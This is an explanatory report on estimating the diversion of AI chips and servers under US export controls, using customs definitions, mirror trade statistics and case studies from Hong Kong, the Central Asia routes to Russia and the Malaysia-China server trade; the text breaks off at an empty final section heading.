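# Measuring trade diversion and transshipment under export controls

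## What counts as diversion, and what records it leaves

Export controls are laws that ban the sale of certain goods to certain countries, buyers or uses, or allow it only under licence. States have long applied them to weapons and to goods with both civil and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also applied them, mainly against China, to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and Taiwanese factories make them. Leakage is the amount or share of controlled goods that reaches banned buyers anyway, often through a third country.

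No agency keeps a record of how much diversion occurs. Successful smugglers file the same papers as honest traders, or none at all. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and to spot diversion through third countries, but the controls provide neither ability. Anyone who wants to measure diversion therefore has to infer it from traces, such as a customs declaration with no matching record on the other side of the border, or a data centre with fewer servers than its owner bought.

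Diversion leaves few records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At around $30,000 a chip, that is fewer than 500 chips. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, put the total in the hundreds of thousands. Both figures can be right, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. But almost all of Epoch AI's figure is inferred, and it depends on what one counts.

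### Lawful detours, smuggling and remote use

Trade diversion is a shift of trade to other partners because a barrier has closed one route. Suppose a Taiwanese server maker that can no longer sell to Shanghai sells instead to a data-centre operator in Malaysia, which keeps the servers there to serve Malaysian customers. Taiwan's exports to China fall and its exports to Malaysia rise, but the companies may not have broken any rule. Dealers may also lawfully resell advanced chips to countries outside the ban, as WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* notes, though the opacity of these resales can allow chips to reach banned buyers.

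Transshipment is sending goods to their final buyer through a third country, called a hub. An everyday, lawful case, given in the *Explanatory Notes* of Malaysia's statistics office (DOSM), is cargo from Thailand that crosses Peninsular Malaysia on its way to Singapore. Customs statisticians use the word more narrowly, for goods that change ships or planes under customs supervision without entering the country's market. They call the Thai cargo "transit". In debates about export controls, the word usually has the wider sense.

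A re-export is an imported good that is exported again without substantial change. Re-exports make up roughly 90% of Hong Kong's exports, according to OECD's *The re-export puzzle* (2026). Unlike transit cargo, re-exported goods formally enter the hub before leaving it, so they belong in its trade statistics.

Evasion is moving controlled goods to a banned destination or buyer in breach of the controls. When the goods are chips, people usually call it smuggling. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over servers built around Nvidia's B300 chip. According to the allegations reported in Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 servers reached mainland China (50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong), and another 56 never left Taiwan.

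Remote use of chips held abroad involves no shipment to China. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models for a Chinese company on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the finished models home.

These categories overlap. If the Taiwanese prosecutors are right, the 50 servers that went through Indonesia were transshipped in the wide sense and evaded the controls. They may also have been re-exports, depending on the papers filed in Indonesia. The licence and the buyer's identity distinguish a lawful re-export from a smuggled one, and trade statistics show neither.

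### One server on its way to China

For example, a factory in Taiwan might assemble a server with eight Nvidia chips and sell it to a company in Malaysia, which resells it to a buyer in China. Most countries largely follow a 2010 United Nations manual when they compile their trade statistics. UN Comtrade, the UN's trade database, sets out the manual's main definitions. If everyone on the route follows the manual and tells the truth, the two sales produce four entries in those statistics.

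| Crossing | Who declares | Value basis | Country in the record | If the server merely transits Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of Taiwan | Taiwanese seller | Export value | Last known destination: Malaysia | Last known destination: China |
| Into Malaysia | Malaysian buyer | Import value | Origin: Taiwan | No entry |
| Out of Malaysia | Malaysian reseller | Export value | Last known destination: China | No entry |
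| Into China | Chinese buyer | Import value | Origin: Taiwan | Origin: Taiwan |

Each declaration carries a product number from the Harmonized System (HS), a customs classification whose first six digits are the same in every country. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Nvidia classifies its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerator boards, the plug-in cards that hold the chips, under 8473.30. Heading 8471 also covers cheap laptops and tablets, and the Taiwanese export data that journalists use give only those four digits. Six-digit codes are narrower, but an ordinary web server and a machine that needs a licence can still share one, because the US controls define their targets by performance and list them under separate numbers, 3A090 and 4A090, that customs statistics do not use.

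At the first crossing, the seller names the country of last known destination. The manual defines this as the last country to which the goods are to be delivered, as far as anyone knows at the time of export. The seller will write "Malaysia" whether they are in on the scheme or have been fooled by the Malaysian buyer and are acting in good faith.

Importers follow a different rule: they name the country of origin. Where several countries had a hand in a product, origin normally goes to a place that substantially transformed it, which for this server would be Taiwan. (Export-control law uses the word differently. Malaysia's trade ministry, in MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), brought such chips under a permit, and a chip of "US origin" in that sense may well count as Taiwanese at the customs desk.)

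Under the two rules, Malaysia records the last leg as an export to China, while China records it as an import from Taiwan. Both countries report truthfully, but Malaysia's export has no matching import in the Chinese figures. Such gaps can also be large in trade that doesn't involve smuggling. In 2024, US and Mexican figures for American semiconductor exports to Mexico differed by about $10.2 billion. The OECD uses the case to illustrate re-exports, since many of those chips came from elsewhere and Mexico recorded them as imports from the countries that made them.

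Importers can partly remedy this by also recording the country of consignment, as the UN manual recommends. SESRIC's *IMTS Concepts and Definitions* (2017), a set of training slides from Malaysia, defines that country as the one that dispatched the goods, provided they were not sold and their legal status did not otherwise change on the way. The field should read "Malaysia" for the server that the Malaysian company bought and resold, but "Taiwan" for a server that only changed planes in Malaysia.

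Whether the server appears in Malaysia's trade statistics depends on how it passes through the country. Malaysia follows the UN guidelines, which exclude goods in transit or customs transshipment, although airlines still issue waybills for such cargo. Goods that enter a free zone or a bonded warehouse count as imports under the general trade system. Under the strict version of the special trade system, they count only once they enter free circulation, so a server could spend a month in a free zone and leave again without appearing in the statistics.

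Published trade data also obscure re-exports, because most countries don't report them separately. The OECD found that only about 30% of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports, and around 20% report the origin as well. In data without separate re-export figures, the server leaving Malaysia would be indistinguishable from an export of a server made there.

All of this assumes that declarants are honest. An evader at the third crossing can give a false destination, declare a different product, or skip the declaration. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so a Chinese importer at the fourth crossing has less reason to disguise the goods than the person who shipped them. Taxes and China's own import rules can still give the importer other reasons to do so.

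### What the declared value includes

The same machine also has different values in export and import statistics. Export statistics use a free-on-board (FOB) value, which is the price of the goods plus the cost of bringing them to the exporting country's border. Import statistics use a cost, insurance and freight (CIF) value, which adds the cost of carrying them from there to the importing country's border.

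Suppose the server sells for $250,000, delivery to the airport costs $500, and freight and insurance to Malaysia cost $2,500. Taiwan should record $250,500 and Malaysia $253,000. The 1% difference is freight and insurance, and researchers have to allow for it before they treat a gap between two countries' records as evidence of diversion. It should be small for goods as valuable for their weight as AI servers.

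The price on an invoice may be neither FOB nor CIF. Under "ex works" terms, the price excludes transport because the buyer collects the goods at the factory. Under "delivered duty paid" terms, it includes transport to the buyer's door and import taxes. Statisticians have to adjust these prices to an FOB or CIF basis, which introduces some error.

The middleman's margin causes a larger distortion. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If the Malaysian company resells the server for one and a half times what it paid and declares that price, the server enters Malaysia at about $250,000 and leaves at $375,000. An evader may instead declare a much lower price.

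### The hub's accounts

Most methods for estimating leakage lean, openly or not, on a piece of bookkeeping. Whatever enters a hub must be somewhere. For a product that the hub does not make itself, over any given period:

*imports = installed + added to stock + recorded re-exports + unrecorded re-exports*

The interesting term is the last, and nobody observes it directly. It has to come out as a remainder:

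*unrecorded re-exports = imports − installed − added to stock − recorded re-exports*

Customs data alone are not enough to measure diversion. Subtracting the hub's recorded re-exports from its imports gives its apparent consumption, the amount it seems to have kept. This figure combines servers in data centres, stock in warehouses and goods that left without being recorded. Separating these requires information from outside the trade statistics, such as a count of installed machines. The methods differ largely in which quantity they try to estimate. For instance, Chinese import records can reveal shipments missing from the hub's export records, and a chipmaker's sales figures offer a check on the hub's imports.

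The equation can also be applied to a single company, which is how one of the largest suspected cases was identified. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by late 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Those chips could have been in storage, at a site that Nvidia did not count, or lawfully sold, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

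Remainders are also fragile because a small percentage error in a large term can produce a large percentage error in the remainder. Suppose a hub imports 100,000 chips, has installed 80,000, has added 5,000 to stock and records re-exports of 10,000, which leaves 5,000 unaccounted for. If the count of installed chips could be 5% too high or too low, the true remainder could be anywhere between 1,000 and 9,000.

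The equation holds for the number of chips, but a middleman's markup breaks it for dollar values. If a hub imports 100 servers at $250,000 each and re-exports 40 of them at $375,000 each, 40% of the servers have left, but the values ($15 million of exports against $25 million of imports) suggest 60%. Researchers often have to use values anyway, because customs data on values are usually better than data on quantities.

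Even an exact figure for unrecorded re-exports would not equal leakage, because some unrecorded goods go to buyers who may lawfully have them, and some smuggled goods are recorded when they leave, under the right code and with Hong Kong as the declared destination. Goods in pure transit enter neither side of the equation, so the hub's trade figures can balance exactly even when smuggled servers pass through its airport.

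### Counting chips or counting computing power

A thousand chips can supply very different amounts of computing power, depending on the model. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity, so that they can add up different models. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many 8-bit arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second, excluding the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

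In Epoch AI's case list, 400 of the older A100 chips count as 126 H100 equivalents (H100e), or about 0.3 each. The list's totals for mixed shipments imply about 2.5 for each of the newer B200s. A smuggler who switches from A100s to B200s therefore moves about eight times as much computing power with the same number of chips, so chip counts and H100e totals can show quite different trends over the same years. The conversion uses only arithmetic speed and omits memory, which matters for running large models.

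### How the rules moved the line

Whether a shipment counts as leakage depends on the rules in force, and the American rules have changed often. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes them.

Before October 2022, the export controls that affected Chinese technology companies mostly targeted particular buyers, such as Huawei in 2019, or chipmaking equipment. Chip leakage roughly meant that a blacklisted company had obtained chips. The rule of 7 October 2022 covered certain advanced chips themselves, along with transactions for supercomputers (summarized by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*). After that, an advanced chip could count as leakage if any buyer in China obtained it, blacklisted or not.

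A year later BIS extended its controls. The new rules took effect on 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* that the rules covered more products and applied beyond China and Macau to other countries that BIS thought posed security or diversion risks. As a result, shipping goods without a licence on the first leg of some diversion routes became a breach in itself. The change also created a break in the data, because some chips that were not controlled in October needed a licence by December.

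Nvidia responded to the controls with weaker models for the Chinese market, including the H20. Between the H20's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of them, which Epoch AI estimates at around 220,000 H100e. None of these imports were leakage. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, so an unlicensed H20 that crossed the border in May was contraband. The United States lifted the restriction in July and some sales later resumed, but by then China had begun to restrict H20 imports itself. A chip smuggled into China in violation of Chinese rules counts as leakage from the US controls only if it also lacked any required US permission.

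In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the rules again, replacing the presumption of denial for certain chips bound for China and Macau with case-by-case review of licence applications. Under one of the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive. Finding one of these chips in a Chinese data centre is therefore no longer enough to show evasion without also knowing when it arrived and under what licence.

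*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how the rule of 19 November 2026 changed what counts as a breach and what exporters must report. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The sale from Taiwan to Malaysia that began the server's journey can therefore now be a breach on its own, even if the server goes no further. The exception comes with reporting duties for exporters, so BIS should receive information about shipments to hubs that is missing from customs statistics. The rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing. The government had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

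The other change concerns remote use. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to align remote access with the existing controls on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other states under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in US chip controls, or roughly 760 H100s. It applies across linked data centres and includes chips that an operator bought for other customers and later reassigned to Chinese ones. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

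Before this rule, remote use was generally lawful. In April 2026, Epoch AI described it as generally permitted, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening, and left it out of its count of smuggled chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also makes contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements, so that status is not quite settled. Smuggled and rented chips are best counted separately because they leave different evidence. A smuggled server has to cross a border, but when a Chinese company rents a thousand chips in Johor, it adds nothing to any country's goods trade, and the evidence is in the cloud provider's contracts and billing records.

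## Comparing exporters' and importers' customs records

When a server travels from Malaysia to China, the Malaysian seller and the Chinese buyer each declare it to their own government. Statisticians call such paired records mirror statistics. Comparing them is an easy way to look for evasion, because most countries publish the figures and the seller and buyer seldom have the same reasons to lie.

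The mirror gap expresses the disagreement as a logged ratio:

*mirror gap = ln(value recorded by the exporter ÷ value recorded by the importer)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The gap is zero when the two values agree, positive when the exporter records more, and negative when the importer records more. A small gap is roughly a percentage difference. For example, if the exporter records $110 million and the importer $100 million, the gap is about 0.10. The gap is 0.69 if the exporter records twice as much as the importer, and −0.69 if it records half as much. Using a ratio also makes the gap for a $5 million product comparable with the gap for a $5 billion product, though a huge ratio on a tiny flow may come from one mistyped form.

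The logarithm is undefined when one side recorded nothing, as it would for a completely hidden flow. Researchers can instead divide the difference between the two values by their sum. The result is +1 when only the exporter recorded the goods and −1 when only the importer did.

### Why honest records disagree

Part of the gap is freight, which only the import values include, so even honestly reported trade has a gap slightly below zero. The gap would be −0.01 for the $250,000 server sent from Taiwan to Malaysia and −0.18 for a bulky cargo whose freight adds a fifth to its price.

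When trade is growing, shipping time creates a lasting gap between the two countries' records. If goods leave in December and arrive in January, the exporter counts them in one year and the importer in the next. In steady trade, goods arriving from the previous year offset those still in transit at the end of this one. But if exports grow by 5% a month and take a month to arrive, recorded imports always trail recorded exports, and the gap stays near 0.05 however long the period. For servers sent by air, the lag is only a few days.

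The rule that importers name the country of origin has larger effects. If Malaysian companies resell $100 million of Taiwanese servers to China and everyone files truthfully, China records $100 million less in imports from Malaysia than Malaysia records in exports to China. China also records $100 million more in imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records in exports to China. These discrepancies affect comparisons between pairs of countries but not China's total imports.

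Free zones can make recorded exports lower or higher than recorded imports. If the exporting country leaves free zones out of its statistics, it does not count goods shipped from them, although the buyer's country counts the import. If the importing country leaves them out, goods sent to its free zones are recorded as exports but not as imports.

Ports that serve neighbouring countries cause similar discrepancies. An American exporter who ships soybeans to Rotterdam may not know that the buyer will send them up the Rhine to Germany, and so names the Netherlands as the destination. If the cargo only passes through the Netherlands in transit, the Dutch record no import, while Germany records one from the United States. Honest reporting then produces a positive American–Dutch gap and a negative American–German gap.

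Goods passing through Hong Kong distort China's figures in the same way, on a far larger scale. *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (Fisman and Wei, 2004) compared the two territories' records for 1998. At the time, Taiwan did not let its firms trade directly with China, so Taiwanese exporters often named Hong Kong as the destination, and someone might change the labels on the way or in a Hong Kong warehouse. In the paper's sample, China's recorded imports from Hong Kong were 14% below Hong Kong's direct exports to China, a log gap of 0.15. But Hong Kong's indirect exports, the goods it passed on from elsewhere, were about five and a half times its direct ones. China is supposed to attribute those goods to the countries they came from. Adding them to Hong Kong's side of the comparison would raise the log gap to 2.0, but the increase would not be evidence of evasion.

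So the size of a single gap means little. It has an honest part and a part due to evasion, and the honest part can be much the larger:

*observed gap = honest gap + gap from evasion*

The gap between exporters' and importers' records reflects freight, routing and paperwork as well as evasion, so analysts look for comparisons in which the legitimate causes cancel out. If those causes stay the same from one year to the next, a change in the gap must come from evasion. If they are the same for two products on the same route, the difference between the products' gaps must come from evasion. The first assumption can fail if a new free zone opens in the same year as the controls, and the second if exporters route expensive goods differently from cheap ones. Subtracting the change in the gap for other goods from the change for controlled goods removes both permanent differences between products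 and any disturbance that affects the whole route, but not a disturbance that affects only the controlled goods.

### Missing imports in China

Fisman and Wei wanted to know how strongly tax evasion responds to the tax rate, which is hard to measure because evaders hide their income. Chinese importers owed a tariff and value-added tax that together averaged 36% and varied widely between products, so they could save money by understating shipments. Hong Kong exporters didn't owe these taxes, so Fisman and Wei treated Hong Kong's recorded direct exports to China as the true flow. They then tested whether China's recorded imports fell further short of those exports for products with higher taxes.

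They began with 5,113 products at the six-digit level of the Harmonized System. More than half had no usable record on at least one side. They also dropped products whose tax rate varied within the six-digit code, and products for which direct exports made up less than 1% of what Hong Kong sent to China. For the remaining 1,663 they estimated a straight line:

*gap for product k = α + β × tax on product k + error*

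The constant α captures any discrepancy not caused by evasion that the products have in common, and β measures how much the gap grows with the tax. The main estimate of β was 2.93, meaning that one extra percentage point of tax widened the gap by about 3%. If one product's tax rate is ten points higher than another's, its ratio of Hong Kong's figure to China's is about 34% higher.

The Hong Kong routing problem remained. Chinese customs wrongly counted some goods from elsewhere as Hong Kong's own, enough to make the average gap across products negative, as if Chinese importers had declared more than Hong Kong had exported. The same tax applied whether a product came directly or indirectly, so importers gained nothing from this error, and there is no reason for it to be more common on highly taxed goods. It distorts α and adds noise, but it should not bias β. When Fisman and Wei kept only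 products with an above-median share of direct exports, the average gap rose above zero.

Their most persuasive check uses tariff exemptions. Many imports from Hong Kong were exempt, and an importer who owes no tariff has much less to gain by cheating. They estimated that the gap did not grow with the tax rate for fully exempt products. Discrepancies caused by freight, timing and routing would hardly depend on whether a product was exempt. They also looked at changes between 1997 and 1998, when Chinese tax rates fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points. The effect was slightly smaller but still statistically significant, although the tax changes explained very little of the overall movement in the gaps.

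The study also tested for misclassification, which means declaring a product under the wrong code. In 1996, China's highest and lowest tax rates within a four-digit furniture heading differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap between exporters' and importers' records was 64% higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least taxed. In 1997 China made its furniture rates uniform, which removed the incentive to declare furniture under a lower-taxed furniture code, and the 64% difference shrank to about 3%.

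To look for this pattern across all products, Fisman and Wei added the average tax on a product's neighbours, meaning the other products under the same four-digit heading:

*gap for product k = α + β₁ × tax on k + β₂ × average tax on k's neighbours + error*

If importers relabel goods, a product should lose more of its recorded imports when neighbouring products are lightly taxed, so β₂, the coefficient on those products' tax, should be negative. The estimates of β₂ were between −3 and −4.6, while the coefficient on the product's own tax rose to between 5.3 and 8.3.

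When the analysis was repeated with quantities instead of values, it indicated that importers were apparently declaring their goods but misclassifying them as products that were cheaper to import. A product's own tax had no clear effect on the quantity gap when it was the only tax in the equation. When the tax on neighbouring products was added, both taxes had an effect, with coefficients of about the same size and opposite sign. Raising the tax on the whole heading would therefore leave the total quantity gap unchanged. The value figures also pointed to some underpricing.

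All this is strong evidence that evasion rises with the tax, but β measures only how fast it rises. People who study chip smuggling mostly want to know the amount of evasion. Estimating that would require knowing what the gap would have been without evasion, and the negative average shows that the raw data are a poor guide to this.

### Goods that vanish on the way to Russia's neighbours

To study a sanction, which has no tax rate to put into such a regression, researchers can compare the products on its list with unlisted products before and after its starting date.

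After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union and its allies banned the sale of many goods to Russia. RFE/RL's *How Central Asia Helps Russia Circumvent Sanctions* describes how some shipments still reached Russian buyers. A Kazakh or Kyrgyz company orders restricted goods for a Russian customer. The goods leave Poland, Finland or the Baltic states with Central Asia listed as the destination and Russia, often along with Belarus, as a transit country. The driver unloads them in Russia, where the customer takes possession of them.

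Engine parts worth $1 million that travelled this way would appear in European records as exports to Kyrgyzstan, but Kyrgyz customs would record no imports because the parts never arrived. If another $1 million of parts did arrive, the European figure would be $2 million and the Kyrgyz figure $1 million, a log gap of 0.69.

Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, looked for such goods, which they call "lost in transit". Their regressions on EU exports use the exporting countries' monthly records for 5,369 product lines from 2017 to 2022. Those records show that more goods left for Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic after the sanctions, but checking whether the goods arrived requires the importers' records. In 2022, recorded arrivals fell relative to recorded departures by about 50 points for sanctioned goods and about 15 points for other goods. The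 missing goods came to about $0.8 billion.

The gap widened by 15 points even for goods that anyone could lawfully sell to Russia. Wartime disruption of transport and paperwork may have contributed, and traders may also have lawfully sold unsanctioned cargo to Russian buyers en route. If these factors affected sanctioned goods equally, evasion could account for about 35 of the 50 points by which the gap widened for those goods.

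That subtraction assumes that goods declared as unsanctioned were correctly labelled. Javorcik (2023) suspected that some were not. Industrial X-ray machines were sanctioned but dental ones were not, so an exporter could declare an industrial machine as dental. European exports of pumps and compressors to Central Asia had also risen substantially, and only some types were sanctioned.

The effect of a false label on the mirror gap depends on where the goods go and how the importer records them. If the "dental" machine disappears in Russia, the gap appears in the figures for dental equipment. Some of the 15 points would then be sanctioned goods in disguise, and the 35 points would be too low an estimate. If the machine reaches Kyrgyzstan and the importer copies the code from the exporter's papers, there is no gap, even if the machine goes on to Russia a week later. If the importer enters the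 correct code instead, dental machines seem to go missing and industrial machines appear with no matching export. Adding the figures for the two codes together removes this last discrepancy, which makes it a quick way to distinguish relabelled goods from lost ones.

The rise in exports of lookalike products could also be innocent. A Russian factory that cannot buy a sanctioned pump may lawfully buy the nearest unsanctioned model, and exports of that model will grow without anybody misclassifying anything. Fisman and Wei could avoid a similar ambiguity because they compared two records of the same shipment. Export growth is measured from only one record, so the growth in pump and compressor exports is a reason to inspect shipments but a weak measure of fraud.

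A later version of the paper gives the lost shipments more prominence. Chupilkin and colleagues treat them as one of two strategies for getting around the sanctions, alongside trade that does pass through the three countries, and describe the method as simple but little documented. Counting only goods that reached a hub and left again would miss the lost shipments.

### Malaysia's missing server exports

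*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, 2026) applies the comparison to AI hardware. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

China recorded $3.8 billion of servers and Malaysia $0.6 billion, a difference of $3.2 billion. China's figure is about 6.3 times Malaysia's, but since both are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5.8 to 7.0. The mirror gap is ln(0.6 ÷ 3.8), or −1.85. On the scale that runs from −1 to +1, the gap is (0.6 − 3.8) ÷ (0.6 + 3.8), or −0.73.

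Adding freight would narrow the gap, but only slightly. At 1% of the value, it would add $6 million to Malaysia's $0.6 billion. Late arrivals also explain little of the gap. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so even if a full month of shipments had left Malaysia in December 2023 and landed in January 2024, they would account for a twentieth of it. Shipments that left in December 2025 and landed after the month ended would offset some of that.

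A middleman's markup could matter more. Suppose a Malaysian firm sells servers to a trading company abroad, which resells them to China at twice the price, and the servers ship directly from Malaysia to China. Malaysia may then record the lower price and China the higher one. Twice the price is the top of the range that Epoch AI gives for smuggled chips. Doubling the price of every server in Malaysia's figures raises the total from $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion. Adding freight and allowing for a month's delay still brings it to less than $1.4 billion, which leaves about $2.4 billion unexplained.

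If Chinese importers followed the origin rule, they would attribute a Taiwanese server resold from Malaysia to Taiwan, and China's figure for imports from Malaysia would be lower than Malaysia's figure for exports to China. It is more than six times higher. Either the servers were made in Malaysia, or Chinese importers wrote "Malaysia" for machines made somewhere else.

Malaysia makes servers. According to TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass assembly of server racks in the southern state of Johor in 2023 and added motherboards in 2024. The American company Super Micro began shipping from new capacity there by the end of 2024, at up to 5,000 racks a month. At that maximum rate, a year's output would be worth $3.8 billion even if each rack cost only about $63,000. China could therefore plausibly have received billions of dollars'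 worth of servers made in Malaysia.

But local production explains why China records the servers as Malaysian better than it explains why they are missing from Malaysia's recorded exports to China. A direct shipment from a factory in Johor to Shenzhen should appear in both countries' figures. For both records to be accurate and still disagree, the servers have to pass through somewhere else. For example, if the factory sells to a distributor in Hong Kong that later finds a buyer on the mainland, Malaysia correctly records an export to Hong Kong and China an import of Malaysian origin. This produces a negative gap between Malaysia and China, like the one in the data.

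Indirect routing is probably the best innocent explanation, and it can be tested with public figures by adding Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong, Singapore and other likely stops to its exports to China. If the sum falls well short of $3.8 billion, routing cannot explain the whole discrepancy. If it is large enough, the next step is to check whether those places recorded re-exports of Malaysian servers to the mainland, since they may have kept the machines or sent them elsewhere. Even a perfect match would explain only why the records differ, not whether the servers were controlled, because controlled servers can travel through Hong Kong as easily as ordinary ones.

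Servers can also leave Malaysia without entering its export figures if they are only in transit. China's import records should still show the real country of origin, so transit explains the discrepancy only if importers or their brokers recorded the place on the waybill instead, as some may well have done. Transit shipments can still be illegal. The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026) reports that the seized servers had gone through the free commercial zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport without the necessary permits.

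Differences in product codes can also create a gap. Servers and accelerator boards have different codes, so a half-assembled machine might count as a part in one country and a computer in the other. As with the X-ray machines, the remedy is to add up the trade under both codes and see whether the gap narrows. That works for honest confusion between neighbouring codes, but it would not catch the servers in Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), which someone had falsely declared as electrical components before re-export. Finding those in the statistics would require a much wider search for exports that China never recorded.

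Fisman and Wei's experience suggests further checks, because the two-year totals show only the size of the gap, which is its least reliable feature. One check is whether Malaysia's and China's records of the server trade already differed this much in 2021, before the United States controlled the chips themselves. Another is to compare the gap with those for ordinary laptops on the same route and for servers sent to China from countries that no one suspects of diversion. A gap that opened only after the controls, and only for servers, would be much harder to explain by routing or brokers' mistakes.

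Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that on 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits, with at least 30 days' notice, for exports of high-performance American AI chips. Exporters therefore did not need that permit for roughly three quarters of the period in Juniewicz's figures. During that time, their main reason to hide a shipment to China would have been that naming China on a form could expose the sale to US investigators or the supplier. If fear of Malaysian customs also played a part, the gap between exporters' and importers' records should have widened after mid-July 2025, unless the permit rule stopped the shipments themselves.

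Given the arithmetic, freight, delays and markups are unlikely to account for most of the $3.2 billion, but indirect routes and differing codes could account for a good deal of it. The figures are therefore quite strong evidence that a large flow of servers reached China without a matching Malaysian record. They are weaker evidence that the servers contained controlled chips, because ordinary servers share the same code. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had since left.

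### Why the gaps have opposite signs

In the Russian case, exporters' records showed goods that were missing from importers' records, and in the Malaysian case the reverse was true. The sign of the gap depends on who stood to lose from a truthful declaration and on which pair of countries the analyst compares.

| Route | Exporter's record | Importer's record | Mirror gap | Where the truth was costly |
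|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong to China, 1998 | Taken as accurate | Too low, or under another code | Grows with the tax | Chinese customs, which collected the tax |
| Europe to Russia's neighbours, 2022 | Present, but with a false destination | Missing, because the goods stayed in Russia | Positive | European customs, which would have stopped goods for Russia |
| Malaysia to China, 2024–25 | Mostly missing | Present | Negative (−1.85) | Malaysian exit, if the servers were controlled |

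In the tax case, the importer's record was unreliable because the importer had the motive to lie. Under export controls, the exporting side usually has that motive. A European firm could not write "Russia" on the form for a sanctioned machine, so it or its customer supplied another destination. A Malaysian reseller of banned servers had similar reasons not to write "China". The Chinese buyer had much less to fear, since selling such chips inside China is not illegal, so it could declare them more or less openly.

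The European and Malaysian cases look opposite partly because researchers examined different legs of the journey. Falsely declaring that goods are going to Kyrgyzstan rather than Russia creates a surplus in recorded exports to Kyrgyzstan and a shortage in recorded exports to Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues measured the surplus. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so outsiders could not calculate the shortage from official Russian import data. China still publishes its import data, so Juniewicz could measure the shortage in the Malaysian case directly.

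If Malaysian exporters named a false destination, Malaysia's records should also show surplus exports to another country, such as servers recorded as leaving for Thailand that Thailand never recorded as arriving. Finding that surplus would indicate the route the servers took. If there is no such surplus, the exporters may have used another product code, sent the servers as transit cargo or filed no declaration. Or the servers may have gone to Hong Kong distributors, as in the innocent explanation, with both Malaysia and Hong Kong recording the first leg.

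The method cannot detect smuggling when the two records agree. They show no gap if the smuggler and the buyer use the same false product code, or if neither files anything. There is also no gap on the first leg of a journey if banned servers travel under their proper code and both records for that leg name Hong Kong. The Malaysian figures do not cover servers that went through Indonesia or Japan, as most of those in the Taiwanese prosecution allegedly did. The $3.2 billion is thus neither a minimum nor a maximum for smuggling, even through Malaysia. Converting it into a number of chips would require knowing what was inside the servers and whether the Chinese importers declared the factory price or the black-market price.

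## Tracing goods into and out of a third country

Researchers can also compare what enters a hub with what leaves it, using two main tests. In the co-movement test, they check whether the hub's imports of a product from the controlling countries rise together with its exports of that product to the target. In the consumption test, they check whether the hub's apparent consumption, including any goods it made itself, exceeds what it could plausibly use.

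Suppose a hub that makes no servers normally imports 100 a year and keeps them all. One year it imports 150, and 50 go on to a banned buyer. If the hub records those exports, its recorded exports rise with its imports and its apparent consumption stays at 100, so only the co-movement test raises suspicion. If nobody records them, its recorded exports stay at zero and its apparent consumption rises to 150, so only the consumption test raises suspicion. A researcher who runs only one test can easily clear a hub by mistake.

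### Hong Kong's re-exports and Chinese tariffs

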